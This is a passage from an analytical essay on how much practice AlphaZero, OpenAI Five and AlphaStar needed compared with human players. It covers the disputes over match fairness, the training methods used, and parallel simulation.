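The AlphaGo Zero in that match was the three-day version. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the later results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) called AlphaGo Zero "the strongest Go player known", which fits the 40-day version better. In the 2018 rematch, AlphaZero won 61% of games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had also trained for 700,000 steps. The 40-day version had trained for 3.1 million. Neither match shows that AlphaZero was stronger than the best AlphaGo Zero.

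The chess result drew the most criticism. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, a collection of reactions from December 2017, quoted Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad objected to the fixed minute per move because Stockfish's programmers had worked hard on deciding when it should think for longer. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) noted that this time limit suited AlphaZero well. Romstad added that the version of Stockfish used was a year old, that it ran more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested, and that its hash table was far too small.

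A chess program stores positions it has already evaluated in a hash table, so that it doesn't have to evaluate them again. DeepMind had given Stockfish one gigabyte for this table. A contributor to the TalkChess forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that Stockfish, at 70 million positions a second and 10 bytes for each, would fill it in little more than a second. A full minute's search would need about 42 gigabytes. Another contributor thought one gigabyte was plenty and asked whether anyone had measured the difference.

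Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading grandmasters, objected to the hardware, telling Doggers that AlphaZero was running on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like his laptop. This confuses training with play. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games but only four in the match, where Stockfish ran 64 parallel threads. The chess news site ChessBase later compared one such chip to a $1,200 graphics card. Romstad's related complaint is more justified. He called the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading given the hardware behind it, and four hours on 5,000 chips is 2.3 chip-years.

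DeepMind answered most of these objections with a new 1,000-game match, published in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess world championship, with 32 gigabytes of hash memory and a database of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 574.5–425.5. It also won separate matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong book of opening moves. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, pointed out that AlphaZero still outscored Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's time and fell behind only with a thirtieth.

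ChessBase described the new result as roughly the same as the old one, but by the Elo formula, AlphaZero's lead had fallen from 100 points to 52. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Romstad had predicted many more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws did rise, from 72% to 84%. The longer time limit may explain some of the increase, since better play on both sides tends to produce draws. The critics were probably right that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but wrong if they thought a fair match would have reversed it.

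Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" because the programs need different kinds of hardware, and this objection can't be fully answered. Stockfish could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero would have been very slow on ordinary processors, so the match compared two combinations of program and machine. The objection matters for ranking chess programs, but much less for comparing AlphaZero with people, since Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player.

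### AlphaZero's practice and a grandmaster's career

A chess grandmaster plays perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 games in a career, counting speed chess. The table compares that range with AlphaZero's practice over the whole training run and over the first four hours, when it caught up with Stockfish. The figures are based on an assumed 80 moves a game and 800 simulations a move.

| Measure | First 4 hours | Whole run (9 hours) |
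|---|---|---|
| Games | 19 million | 44 million |
| Grandmaster careers | 190–1,900 | 440–4,400 |
| Years of non-stop play, at 4 hours a game | 8,700 | 20,000 |
| Years of non-stop play, at 10 minutes a game | 360 | 840 |
| Positions on the board | 1.5 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Positions visited in search | Up to 1.2 trillion | Up to 2.8 trillion |

The number of careers is a fairer comparison than the number of years, which depends heavily on the pace of play. Someone who played tournament chess for 40 hours a week would need about 37,000 years to get through the first 19 million games, while someone who played only speed chess would need about 1,500.

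The trillions of positions visited in search look like the biggest gap of all, but most of that comes from the number of games. In DeepMind's 2018 announcement, Silver and colleagues estimated that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, against tens of thousands for AlphaZero in a match and tens of millions for a traditional chess program. AlphaZero considered far fewer in training than in matches. If the estimate for grandmasters is right, its 800 simulations per move were only a few times what a strong human does. (The earlier estimate of twentyfold assumed a slower human rate.)

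More than half of the training games came after AlphaZero had caught up with Stockfish, and they seem to have added little. The two programs were level after four hours of training, in games at one second a move. At the end of training, AlphaZero led by 100 Elo points in the first match and 52 in the second, so the last 25 million games probably added no more than about 100 points. They may have added less, because the matches allowed much more thinking time, and in the preprint's tests AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did.

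AlphaZero must have passed the best human players before it passed Stockfish. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then one of the world's top grandmasters, told Doggers, "I wouldn't even dream of winning one game against Stockfish." In the preprint, AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after four hours and about 19 million games, so it must have needed fewer games than that to pass the best humans. The point when it caught up with Stockfish is sometimes confused with when it became superhuman, or with the end of training. Buchner (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, wrote that AlphaZero needed about 20 million games to become superhuman and 44 million to beat Stockfish.

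It is hard to say how many fewer, because DeepMind measured AlphaZero's progress in chess against Stockfish, and no grandmaster played the half-trained versions. The 190 to 1,900 careers in the table are therefore an upper limit on the practice AlphaZero needed to overtake people at chess. In Go, AlphaGo Zero needed between 40 and 250 careers to pass a program that had beaten a champion.

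## 45,000 years of Dota 2 in OpenAI Five

AlphaZero's search gave its network better moves to copy in every position. OpenAI Five had no search, so it had to learn from how its games turned out. Each game involved thousands of decisions, with much of the map hidden.

### How hard the game is

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so a typical 45-minute match lasts about 81,000 frames. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a match, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and collects gold and experience to make it stronger. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess what the enemy is doing elsewhere.

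Berner and colleagues counted the actions available to OpenAI Five in its games against the world champions. The average ranged from 8,000 to 80,000 depending on the hero, compared with about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go. Each action combined a command, such as "attack" or "move", with details such as a target unit or a spot on a nine-by-nine grid. Only about eight commands were available at a time, and many combinations differed little, like walking to one spot or to the one beside it, so the choice was easier than it would have been among thousands of very different actions.

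The delay between a decision and its consequences was probably the greater difficulty. OpenAI admitted that its researchers had expected such long games to require fundamentally new methods, but they used an existing algorithm on a much larger scale.

### The network and its training

OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million adjustable numbers and received about 16,000 values describing the visible game at each step. It was recurrent, meaning it carried a memory from one step to the next and could take account of things that were no longer visible. Five identical copies of the network each controlled one hero. Each copy had its own memory and an input identifying its hero.

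The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, compares what happened after an action with what the network's value had predicted. The difference is the advantage, *A*. If it is positive, the action becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. One lucky fight could push the policy too far, so the algorithm limits how much it can gain from each change. It adjusts the network to increase the average of

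min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*)

Here *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. OpenAI set ε to 0.2. Suppose the network had a 10% chance of attacking, it attacked, and things went better than predicted. Raising that chance to 12% improves the score, but going higher adds nothing until new games come in. If things went worse than predicted, lowering the chance below 8% adds nothing.

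Later rewards counted for less than immediate ones. OpenAI began training with a time horizon of about one minute and gradually extended it to 14 minutes. With a three-minute horizon, a reward three minutes away counts for about 37% of its value, and with a 14-minute horizon it counts for 81%. When Berner and colleagues lengthened the horizon of an already skilled version to between 6 and 12 minutes, it won more games, so it was evidently learning from consequences that far away.

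The rewards themselves came from the developers' knowledge of the game. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

A kill carried a penalty, but it also brought so much gold and experience that the total reward was still positive. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time, because stronger heroes earn more late in a match and the program would otherwise have neglected the opening. A barracks destroyed after half an hour was therefore worth 1.3 rather than 6. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so that the two sides could not both profit by leaving each other alone.

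A setting called team spirit controlled how much teammates shared their rewards. If one hero earned 1 point and its four teammates earned nothing, a team spirit of 0.3 gave that hero 0.76 and the others 0.06 each. At 1, all five received 0.2. OpenAI started at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training, because an agent learns more easily from rewards for its own actions early in training.

These rewards were a good but imperfect guide to winning. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's numbers to zero made it win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because it hardly changed the total of the hand-designed rewards. In a small experiment, a five-hero version whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost still learned to beat OpenAI's hand-coded bot consistently, though it needed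 much more experience.

In 20% of training games, the network played against past versions of itself. The program lowered a version's score each time the current network beat it and used these scores to choose opponents, so versions that were still hard to beat came up more often. The network did not learn by imitating human matches. The program used human data only to vary the heroes' equipment during training, by sampling from what people usually bought.

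### 45,000 years in human careers

OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced the 45,000-year total on stage in April 2019, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). Training records published by Berner and colleagues show that the network went through about 7 million updates, each using 1 to 3 million moments of play. That makes 7 to 22 trillion moments in total. At 7.5 decisions a second, 45,000 years of play comes to about 11 trillion, which is within that range, so the figure is plausible.

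OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota 2, or 394 million hours, in ten calendar months. That equals 20,000 to 33,000 careers, using Brockman's figure of 12,000 to 20,000 hours per career. At 45 minutes a match, it is roughly 500 million matches, about twelve times as many games as AlphaZero played in its chess run.

The 45,000-year total counts each match once. Counting each hero's play separately would make it 225,000 years. NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* gave a per-hero figure of 900 years a day alongside the usual 180.

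Berner and colleagues estimate that OpenAI Five had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute by the championship match. The total was 820 when OpenAI switched the program off nine days later. Both figures have a margin of error of 50, so either is consistent with the 800 in OpenAI's announcement (2019).

### From one hero to five

OpenAI started with a simpler version of the game, one player against one. In 2017, its bot beat leading professionals at The International, Dota 2's annual world championship. They included the fan favourite Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, according to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players*. The bot reacted in an average of 67 milliseconds, roughly a quarter of a typical person's reaction time. Dozens of professionals later practised against it.

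The bot had beaten professionals on stage, but people could still find weaknesses and beat it. One test player did so consistently, then began to lose after OpenAI varied the training games more widely. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had known clever strategies would work against this bot.

The five-hero program was beating amateurs by June 2018 and went on to play these teams:

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost |
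|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

In the first of these matches, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for the program to play in the third game. OpenAI (2018) reported that the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began. It lost after 36 minutes.

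OpenAI Five had played about 10,000 years of Dota 2, equal to 4,400 to 7,300 professional careers, by the time of its games at The International on 22 and 23 August, but it lost both. PC Gamer wrote that repeatedly killing weak supporting heroes is worth less than killing the rich ones, and that both human teams seemed to notice this. The teams also trapped the bots in situations they didn't know how to escape. Berner and colleagues describe earlier versions as favouring large fights over gathering resources, which won quickly when it worked but left them unable to recover if they fell behind. Both losses were long, at 52 and 46 minutes.

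Another possible explanation was a rule change a few days before the first game. Until then, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that brings items from the shop. This gave the heroes a constant supply of healing and let them keep attacking. The new rules gave each team a single courier that the enemy could kill. Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) suggested that comparing the August matches was unfair because the rules kept changing. But OpenAI said in *The International 2018* (2018) that it did not think the courier change had caused the defeats. It blamed too little training, remaining bugs and the parts of the program that still followed hand-written rules.

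More training seems to explain most of the improvement. Between August and April, OpenAI Five's experience grew four and a half times. Its compute grew eightfold, in part because OpenAI enlarged the network. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, but this somewhat exaggerates the improvement because they played on a newer release of Dota 2 that only the April version had trained on.

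### OG and the public Arena

OpenAI Five beat OG in games of 38 and 21 minutes. Two wins are weak evidence by themselves, because an equally good team would win both games a quarter of the time. The ten earlier wins against professional teams make the evidence much stronger, since an evenly matched team would win twelve in a row about once in 4,000 attempts. However, the opponents and the program's version varied over those six months.

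OG may not have been playing at its best. GosuGamers called the event a show match, outside the usual professional format, and wrote that the players seemed to be having fun. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reported that OG opened with an unorthodox line-up meant to exploit the program's supposed weaknesses.

The choice of heroes may also have put OG at a disadvantage. OpenAI had calculated the program's predicted chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible pairings of teams, and used these predictions to choose heroes from an unusually small set. In the first game, OG's first pick raised the program's estimate of its own chances from 53% to 65%. If that estimate was right, the program gained a sizeable advantage before the match began.

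A few days later, OpenAI tested whether the public could find a weakness that OG had missed. In the OpenAI Five Arena, open from 18 to 21 April 2019, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Its wins included 3,140 games that people abandoned, some straight after choosing heroes. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

The Arena is better evidence of OpenAI Five's robustness than of its strength, because most of the opponents were presumably far weaker than OG. Even as a test of robustness it was limited, since the average team played little more than two games and had hardly any time to find a weakness and practise exploiting it. OpenAI Five's 42 losses were to fewer than 42 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

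### Was it superhuman?

Early critics had a strong case. In 2018 Inverse compared OpenAI's version of the game to tee-ball, baseball for small children, because it left out two basic parts of Dota 2: wards, which reveal hidden areas of the map, and Roshan, a powerful monster that teams compete to kill. OpenAI later added both. Some of the restrictions that remained when OpenAI Five played OG affect the claim more than others.

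The missing items probably matter least. OpenAI removed four items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have complicated the program. Neither side could use them. Human experts lost some familiar options, but the program might have handled several units well with training.

OpenAI Five used hand-written rules to buy the heroes' equipment, choose which abilities to improve and control the courier. Berner and colleagues argued that the program could have become even stronger by learning these decisions, but saw no need because it was already superhuman. This is a reasonable defence of the match result, since the rules were part of the system that beat OG, but it is less convincing for the claim that the program taught itself Dota 2. People had worked out sensible purchases in advance, and the program never had to learn how to adapt them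 to an opponent.

The use of game data instead of pixels is harder to judge. OpenAI defended the choice by saying that it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, that drawing every frame would have multiplied the compute many times, and that the program received only information a person could also find out. The first two points explain the choice but don't show whether it gave the program an advantage. The third was not always true. OpenAI's list of changes says that "cheating" observations were removed on 18 August 2018, so the version that beat the former professionals two weeks earlier apparently had information it should not have had.

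By the OG match, OpenAI had reduced the program's advantage in speed. Its average reaction time had risen from 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to 217, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple visual test. But it still received the exact health and position of every visible unit at every step. Berner and colleagues noted that it judged unusually well when a badly wounded hero could risk an attack, and exact numbers must help with that. Better information cannot explain the whole result, because the program had the same kind of data when it lost at The International.

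The most important qualification to the claim is that OpenAI Five played with only 17 of the 117 heroes. Using all 117 would raise the number of possible team pairings from 4.9 million to about 22 million billion, and professionals spend years learning how the heroes work together. In a small experiment, a program training with 80 heroes learned about 20% more slowly than one training with 17, and Berner and colleagues suggested that a full-scale version might need only about 20% more training. But the experiment covered only the early stages of training, and its test games used just five heroes, so it could not show how long the program would need to master all 80.

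OpenAI's real attempt went less well. It spent several weeks training the program with up to 25 heroes. The program reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but it improved too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match, and OpenAI did not have time to find out why. OpenAI went back to the smaller set of heroes and later retired the program without it having played the full game.

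The restriction also affects the comparison with human careers. A professional may specialise in a few heroes but has to know how to play against any of the 117, and learns all this in 12,000 to 20,000 hours of practice. OpenAI Five spent almost all of its 45,000 years on 17 heroes. To learn the full game, it would probably have needed even more than the 20,000 to 33,000 careers' worth of play it had.

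## Human replays and league training in AlphaStar

OpenAI's engineers guided OpenAI Five with rewards for gold, kills and destroyed buildings. DeepMind rewarded AlphaStar mainly for winning and guided it with 971,000 recorded games between human players. AlphaStar learned to imitate those games before it started playing against other versions of itself.

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, and AlphaStar had roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

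### Why self-play alone fell short

DeepMind's October 2019 announcement of the final version, *AlphaStar*, compares three Protoss units to rock, paper and scissors. Stalkers shoot down flying Void Rays, Immortals beat Stalkers on the ground, and Void Rays attack Immortals from the air, where Immortals can't hit them. An agent trained by plain self-play can therefore cycle through these armies, forgetting how to beat the earlier ones. Fictitious self-play is a known remedy in which the agent plays all its past versions equally often. DeepMind tried methods of this kind and still did not get strong agents.

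Self-play can also miss good strategies. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. To switch to aircraft, it would have to put up the right buildings in the right order, produce the new units and control them well. Its clumsy first attempts would lose games, so training would push it back towards ground units. A program exploring more or less at random has almost no chance of completing the thousands of steps needed to discover that aircraft can win.

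### Imitating human players

DeepMind's replays came from players in the top 22% of the game's public ladder, which uses a rating called MMR that works much like Elo. At each moment in a replay, the network learned to predict the player's next action from the information available to the player and a summary of the player's strategy. The summary listed the first 20 buildings and units in order, and everything the player had during the game. The network then trained further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 MMR. Imitation alone produced agents that ranked, on average, above 84% of human players.

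Reinforcement learning started from this imitation network. AlphaStar received the same +1, 0 or −1 for each result as AlphaZero, and in some games it earned extra reward for following a strategy sampled from a human replay. It also paid a penalty throughout training for drifting away from human play. The penalty is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, called the KL divergence:

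*D* = Σ_a *h*(*a*) · log(*h*(*a*) / *p*(*a*))

Here *h*(*a*) is the imitation network's probability for action *a*, and *p*(*a*) is AlphaStar's current probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in some position the imitation network starts a building for ground units 70% of the time and one for aircraft 30% of the time. If AlphaStar does the same, the penalty is 0. If it shifts to 80% and 20%, the penalty is 0.03, but at 99% and 1% it is 0.78, and it keeps growing as the 1% approaches zero. AlphaStar could therefore change how often it used a human strategy, but dropping one completely brought a large penalty.

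During training, the simulator also gave AlphaStar's value function the information the opponent could see, which helped it estimate more accurately who was winning. In a small-scale test, agents trained this way won 82% of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for agents trained without the extra information. AlphaStar used the value function only in training, so it did not have this information when it played people.

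### The league

DeepMind trained twelve agents at once. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of them, which formed a league of almost 900 by the end.

The main agents had to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against past players of all kinds. The other 15% went to old main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters. Opponents that were harder to beat came up more often. If an agent's win rate against an opponent is *x*, that opponent's share of the games is proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, and a larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With *p* set to 2 and three invented opponents, the shares are:

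| Opponent | Agent's win rate | (1 − *x*)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01 | 1% |
| B | 50% | 0.25 | 28% |
| C | 20% | 0.64 | 71% |

Fictitious self-play would have spent a third of the games on A, which the agent already beats nine times out of ten.

The main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. An exploiter might perfect a surprise attack that most opponents would stop easily, but if it worked on a main agent, that agent had to learn to stop it. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind added a copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation network so that it would look for a new weakness. The league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. DeepMind compared exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing his flaws.

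In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, project co-lead Oriol Vinyals discussed a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings. He credited the exploiters in particular with this move, because one of them would probably have slipped through any gap.

DeepMind tested the league's parts in shorter training runs, rating the resulting main agents against a fixed set of opponents. Main agents trained without exploiters, on a mixture of self-play and games against difficult past opponents, reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play reached 1,519, only 21 points below the mixture, but its agents were much more forgetful. Their win rate against the past version they found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with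 71% for the mixture. This suggests that cycling made the agents less reliable without making them much weaker on average. All of these agents had first learned from human games, so the comparison is only weak evidence about self-play from scratch.

A league doesn't guarantee variety either. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's method for Zerg with much less computing power and found that the strategies in their league were still too similar after five days. They got more variety by starting some exploiters from six different networks, each trained further on human games that featured particular units or strategies.

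### What the human games were worth

Vinyals and colleagues also removed the human data piece by piece. On their rating scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot 418 and its "Elite" bot 603.

| Training method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
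| The same, with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the Very Easy bot. Reinforcement learning raised the imitation-trained agent's rating by only 84 Elo points until DeepMind added a penalty for departing from the policy learned from human replays, which raised it by another 380. The penalty probably helped because, without it, the agent soon abandoned most of the strategies it had learned from people.

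These tests used one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and 10 billion training steps, about a twentieth of what each agent received in the final run. So they don't prove that an agent without human data could never learn the game. DeepMind thought there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge, which may be right for an agent that learns only from wins and losses. But OpenAI Five learned a longer game without imitating anyone, using intermediate rewards and far more play, neither of which AlphaStar had in the published tests.

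### How many years AlphaStar played

The 200 years of play usually cited for AlphaStar refers to an earlier version. DeepMind's January 2019 post about that version, *AlphaStar*, reports "up to 200 years" of play for each agent in a 14-day league. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, quotes an explanation that this was the most any agent played, about ten million games. PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers at StarCraft* gave the same figure for the 44-day run that produced the final version.

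Vinyals and colleagues give no total in years for the 44-day run, but their other numbers allow an estimate. Each agent's training processed about 50,000 steps a second for 3.8 million seconds. It used each piece of data twice, so only half of those steps were new play. In its matches, AlphaStar waited an average of 370 milliseconds between one look at the game and the next, so:

50,000 × 3.8 million ÷ 2 × 0.37 seconds ≈ 35 billion seconds ≈ 1,100 years

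This assumes that the processing speed stayed constant and that AlphaStar acted at the same pace in training as in matches. Two rough checks give similar totals. Han and colleagues estimated a speed of 46,000 steps a second from how often DeepMind saved copies of the main agents, which gives about 1,000 years. The final run used twice as many chips per agent as the January league and lasted about three times as long, so scaling up the 200 years gives about 1,260.

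Rock Paper Shotgun, which interviewed Vinyals about the final version, reported his much lower estimate of roughly 200 human years. He may have been repeating the January number. The figures would roughly agree if the 50,000 steps were single ticks of the game's clock, at 45 milliseconds each, but the paper calls them agent steps, and one agent step can cover several ticks. Playing only 200 years in 44 days would also mean that the games ran at a tenth of normal speed, since each agent had 16,000 matches running at once. The higher estimate is more likely, though it could be off by several hundred years.

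At 1,100 years each, the twelve agents played about 13,000 years in total. No one seems to have estimated how many hours a StarCraft professional practices over a career, but if the total is similar to the 12,000 to 20,000 hours suggested for Dota 2, one agent had 480 to 800 careers of practice and the whole league had about 6,000 to 10,000. The figure for one agent is the better comparison with a person, whose total doesn't include the hours her practice partners put in. But the main agents depended on the exploiters, so the league's total better reflects how much play it took to produce AlphaStar.

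The human replays add little to these totals. At ten minutes each, 971,000 games come to about 18 years, less than 2% of what a single agent played. But the players in those games had already worked out which openings were safe, which units beat which and when to attack, and AlphaStar started with much of that knowledge. It therefore used its 1,100 years of play to improve on human play, and it is not known how many years it would have needed to learn the game from scratch. Human professionals also learn from other people's games, so in this respect AlphaStar is easier to compare with people than AlphaZero is.

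### The January matches and the dispute over speed

In December 2018 the earlier version played two professionals in private. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and, a week later, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Stokel-Walker (2019), in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*, gave their world rankings as 44th and 13th. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. TLO normally plays Zerg. He had prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss and called himself "not pro level" with that race, according to Synced (2019). MaNa specialised in Protoss, so his defeat is the stronger evidence. But the players faced a different agent in each game, so neither could use a weakness he had spotted in one agent against the next.

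DeepMind said in January that AlphaStar had averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Critics replied that averages don't show how fast a player acts in battle. People inflate their counts by pressing the same key repeatedly or switching between groups of units, while nearly all of AlphaStar's actions had a purpose. Korzekwa compared five-second bursts in 15 games between professionals and in MaNa's five games against AlphaStar. During combat, professionals typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, with no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar reached at least nearly 500 in every win against MaNa, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa judged for himself which bursts counted as combat, so the numbers are approximate, but the gap is large enough that speed probably helped AlphaStar considerably.

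The other complaint was that AlphaStar saw everything within sight of its units at once, whereas a person sees only one screenful of the map in detail and has to move the camera around. Irpan (2019) described a game in which MaNa sent in Dark Templars, which are invisible to most units. The instant the Dark Templars came into range, AlphaStar started building Observers, which can detect them. Irpan thought no human could have reacted that quickly.

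DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. As evidence, it trained a version that had to move a camera, and that version was almost as strong in internal tests. But MaNa beat it in a live game on the day of the announcement. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* describes how he scouted its army, found many Stalkers and responded with Immortals. The loss doesn't settle the argument about the camera, because the new version had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa noted that agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa in December.

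For the final version, DeepMind made AlphaStar use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO, who by then was advising the team and co-wrote the paper, thought the new conditions were fair. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that the earlier style had been "a little bit degenerate", often relying on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack, and that AlphaStar's strategies became more varied soon after DeepMind added the limits. His account supports the critics' view of the January matches. AlphaStar kept some smaller advantages, such as exact numbers for the units it could see.

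### Grandmaster level

In 2019 the final version played anonymously on the game's European server, on four of the seven maps then in rotation, against people who had agreed that they might face it. It earned ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, all at Grandmaster level and above 99.8% of ranked players. The imitation agents had averaged 3,699, so league training added an average of more than 2,300 points.

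These ratings do not show that AlphaStar was better than the best humans. The server had about 90,000 ranked players, so the top 0.15% includes about 135 people. TLO's rating was 6,336, slightly above AlphaStar's best. The final ratings come from only 30 games with each race, so each could easily be wrong by 100 points or more. AlphaStar won 61 of the 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. In the same article, the AI researcher Dave Churchill said that it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

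The one piece of evidence on the other side is TLO's report, in tweets, that AlphaStar beat Serral, one of the world's best players, 4–1 at the BlizzCon gaming convention in November 2019. Other posters relayed the tweets in a StarCraft forum thread that includes a post by franzji (2019). The games were informal, Serral played without his own equipment or keyboard settings, and the posters disagreed about which races were involved. At most, the games suggest that AlphaStar could beat a top player who was at a disadvantage.

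Opponents in the ladder test also didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and had little chance to study it, though studying opponents matters in professional play. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't directly measure how well it would do against people who played it repeatedly. There are reasons to doubt it would have done well. In ladder games that players believed were against AlphaStar, Korzekwa found it trapping its own units behind its buildings and sticking with tactics that weren't working. MaNa said he could still spot some of the final version's weaknesses. His live game in January is the closest thing to a test of repeated play. He had already lost to AlphaStar five times and had five weeks to think about those games, and he won, though against a less trained version.

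## How parallel simulation fits centuries of play into days

AlphaStar's league played about 13,000 years of StarCraft II in 44 days, and OpenAI Five averaged 250 years of Dota 2 for each day of training. Their developers reached these totals by running nearly 200,000 games at once and pooling the results. OpenAI Five's individual games ran at only about half their normal speed, and AlphaStar's probably did too.

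### How the machines share the work

Berner and colleagues describe a training system with four kinds of machine. Ordinary processors ran the games. At each step, they sent the visible state of the game to a pool of graphics chips, which ran the network and returned an action for each hero. The chips handled requests in batches of about 60, because a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and takes little longer to process 60 inputs than one.

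A second pool of graphics chips, the optimizers, adjusted the network. Each optimizer calculated a change from its own share of the data, and all of them applied the average, so their copies of the network stayed identical. Every 32 updates, they sent a new version to a central store, where the chips that chose the actions collected it.

The machines in such a loop can easily waste time waiting for one another. OpenAI let each game run on while the network chose an action, so the action arrived one step late. This slowed the program's reactions but kept both sets of machines busy. The game machines also sent off their data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, without waiting for the match to end. A match could take up to two hours at the reduced speed, so waiting for complete matches by the latest network would have limited the optimizers to one update every two hours, instead of about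 one every two seconds.

Berner and colleagues compared this overlap with a stricter system, which trained only on data from the current network and used each piece of data at most once. The two systems learned about equally well per update, but the overlapping one reached the same early level of skill nearly three times as fast.

AlphaStar's system was similar, except that each of its twelve agents had its own set of machines. According to Vinyals and colleagues, one agent's 16,000 matches ran on the equivalent of about 150 processors with 28 cores each. Sixteen TPU devices chose the actions, and a separate group of TPUs updated the network and sent out a fresh copy every ten seconds. AlphaZero divided its chips much less evenly, using 5,000 TPUs to play games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Playing took far more calculation because the program ran 800 simulations before every move.

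### The number of copies and their speed

A simple formula gives the amount of play such a system produces:

experience per day = number of copies × speed relative to real time

OpenAI Five played 250 years of games every day, or about 91,000 days' worth. With each game running at half normal speed, that takes about 182,000 games at once. This estimate fits the 80,000 to 172,800 processors that Berner and colleagues list for running games, at one or two games per processor.

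OpenAI ran the games at half speed because it could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. Suppose a group of machines can run 100 games at normal speed or 210 at half speed. Every hour, they produce 100 hours of play at normal speed or 105 at half speed, so the slower setting gives the network more data even though each match takes twice as long.

Each AlphaStar agent played 16,000 matches at once, which at normal speed would have given it 44 years of play a day. The earlier estimate of 1,100 years in 44 days comes to 25 years a day, which implies that the games ran at a little under 60% of normal speed. Together, the twelve agents played 192,000 matches at once, or about 300 years of play a day.

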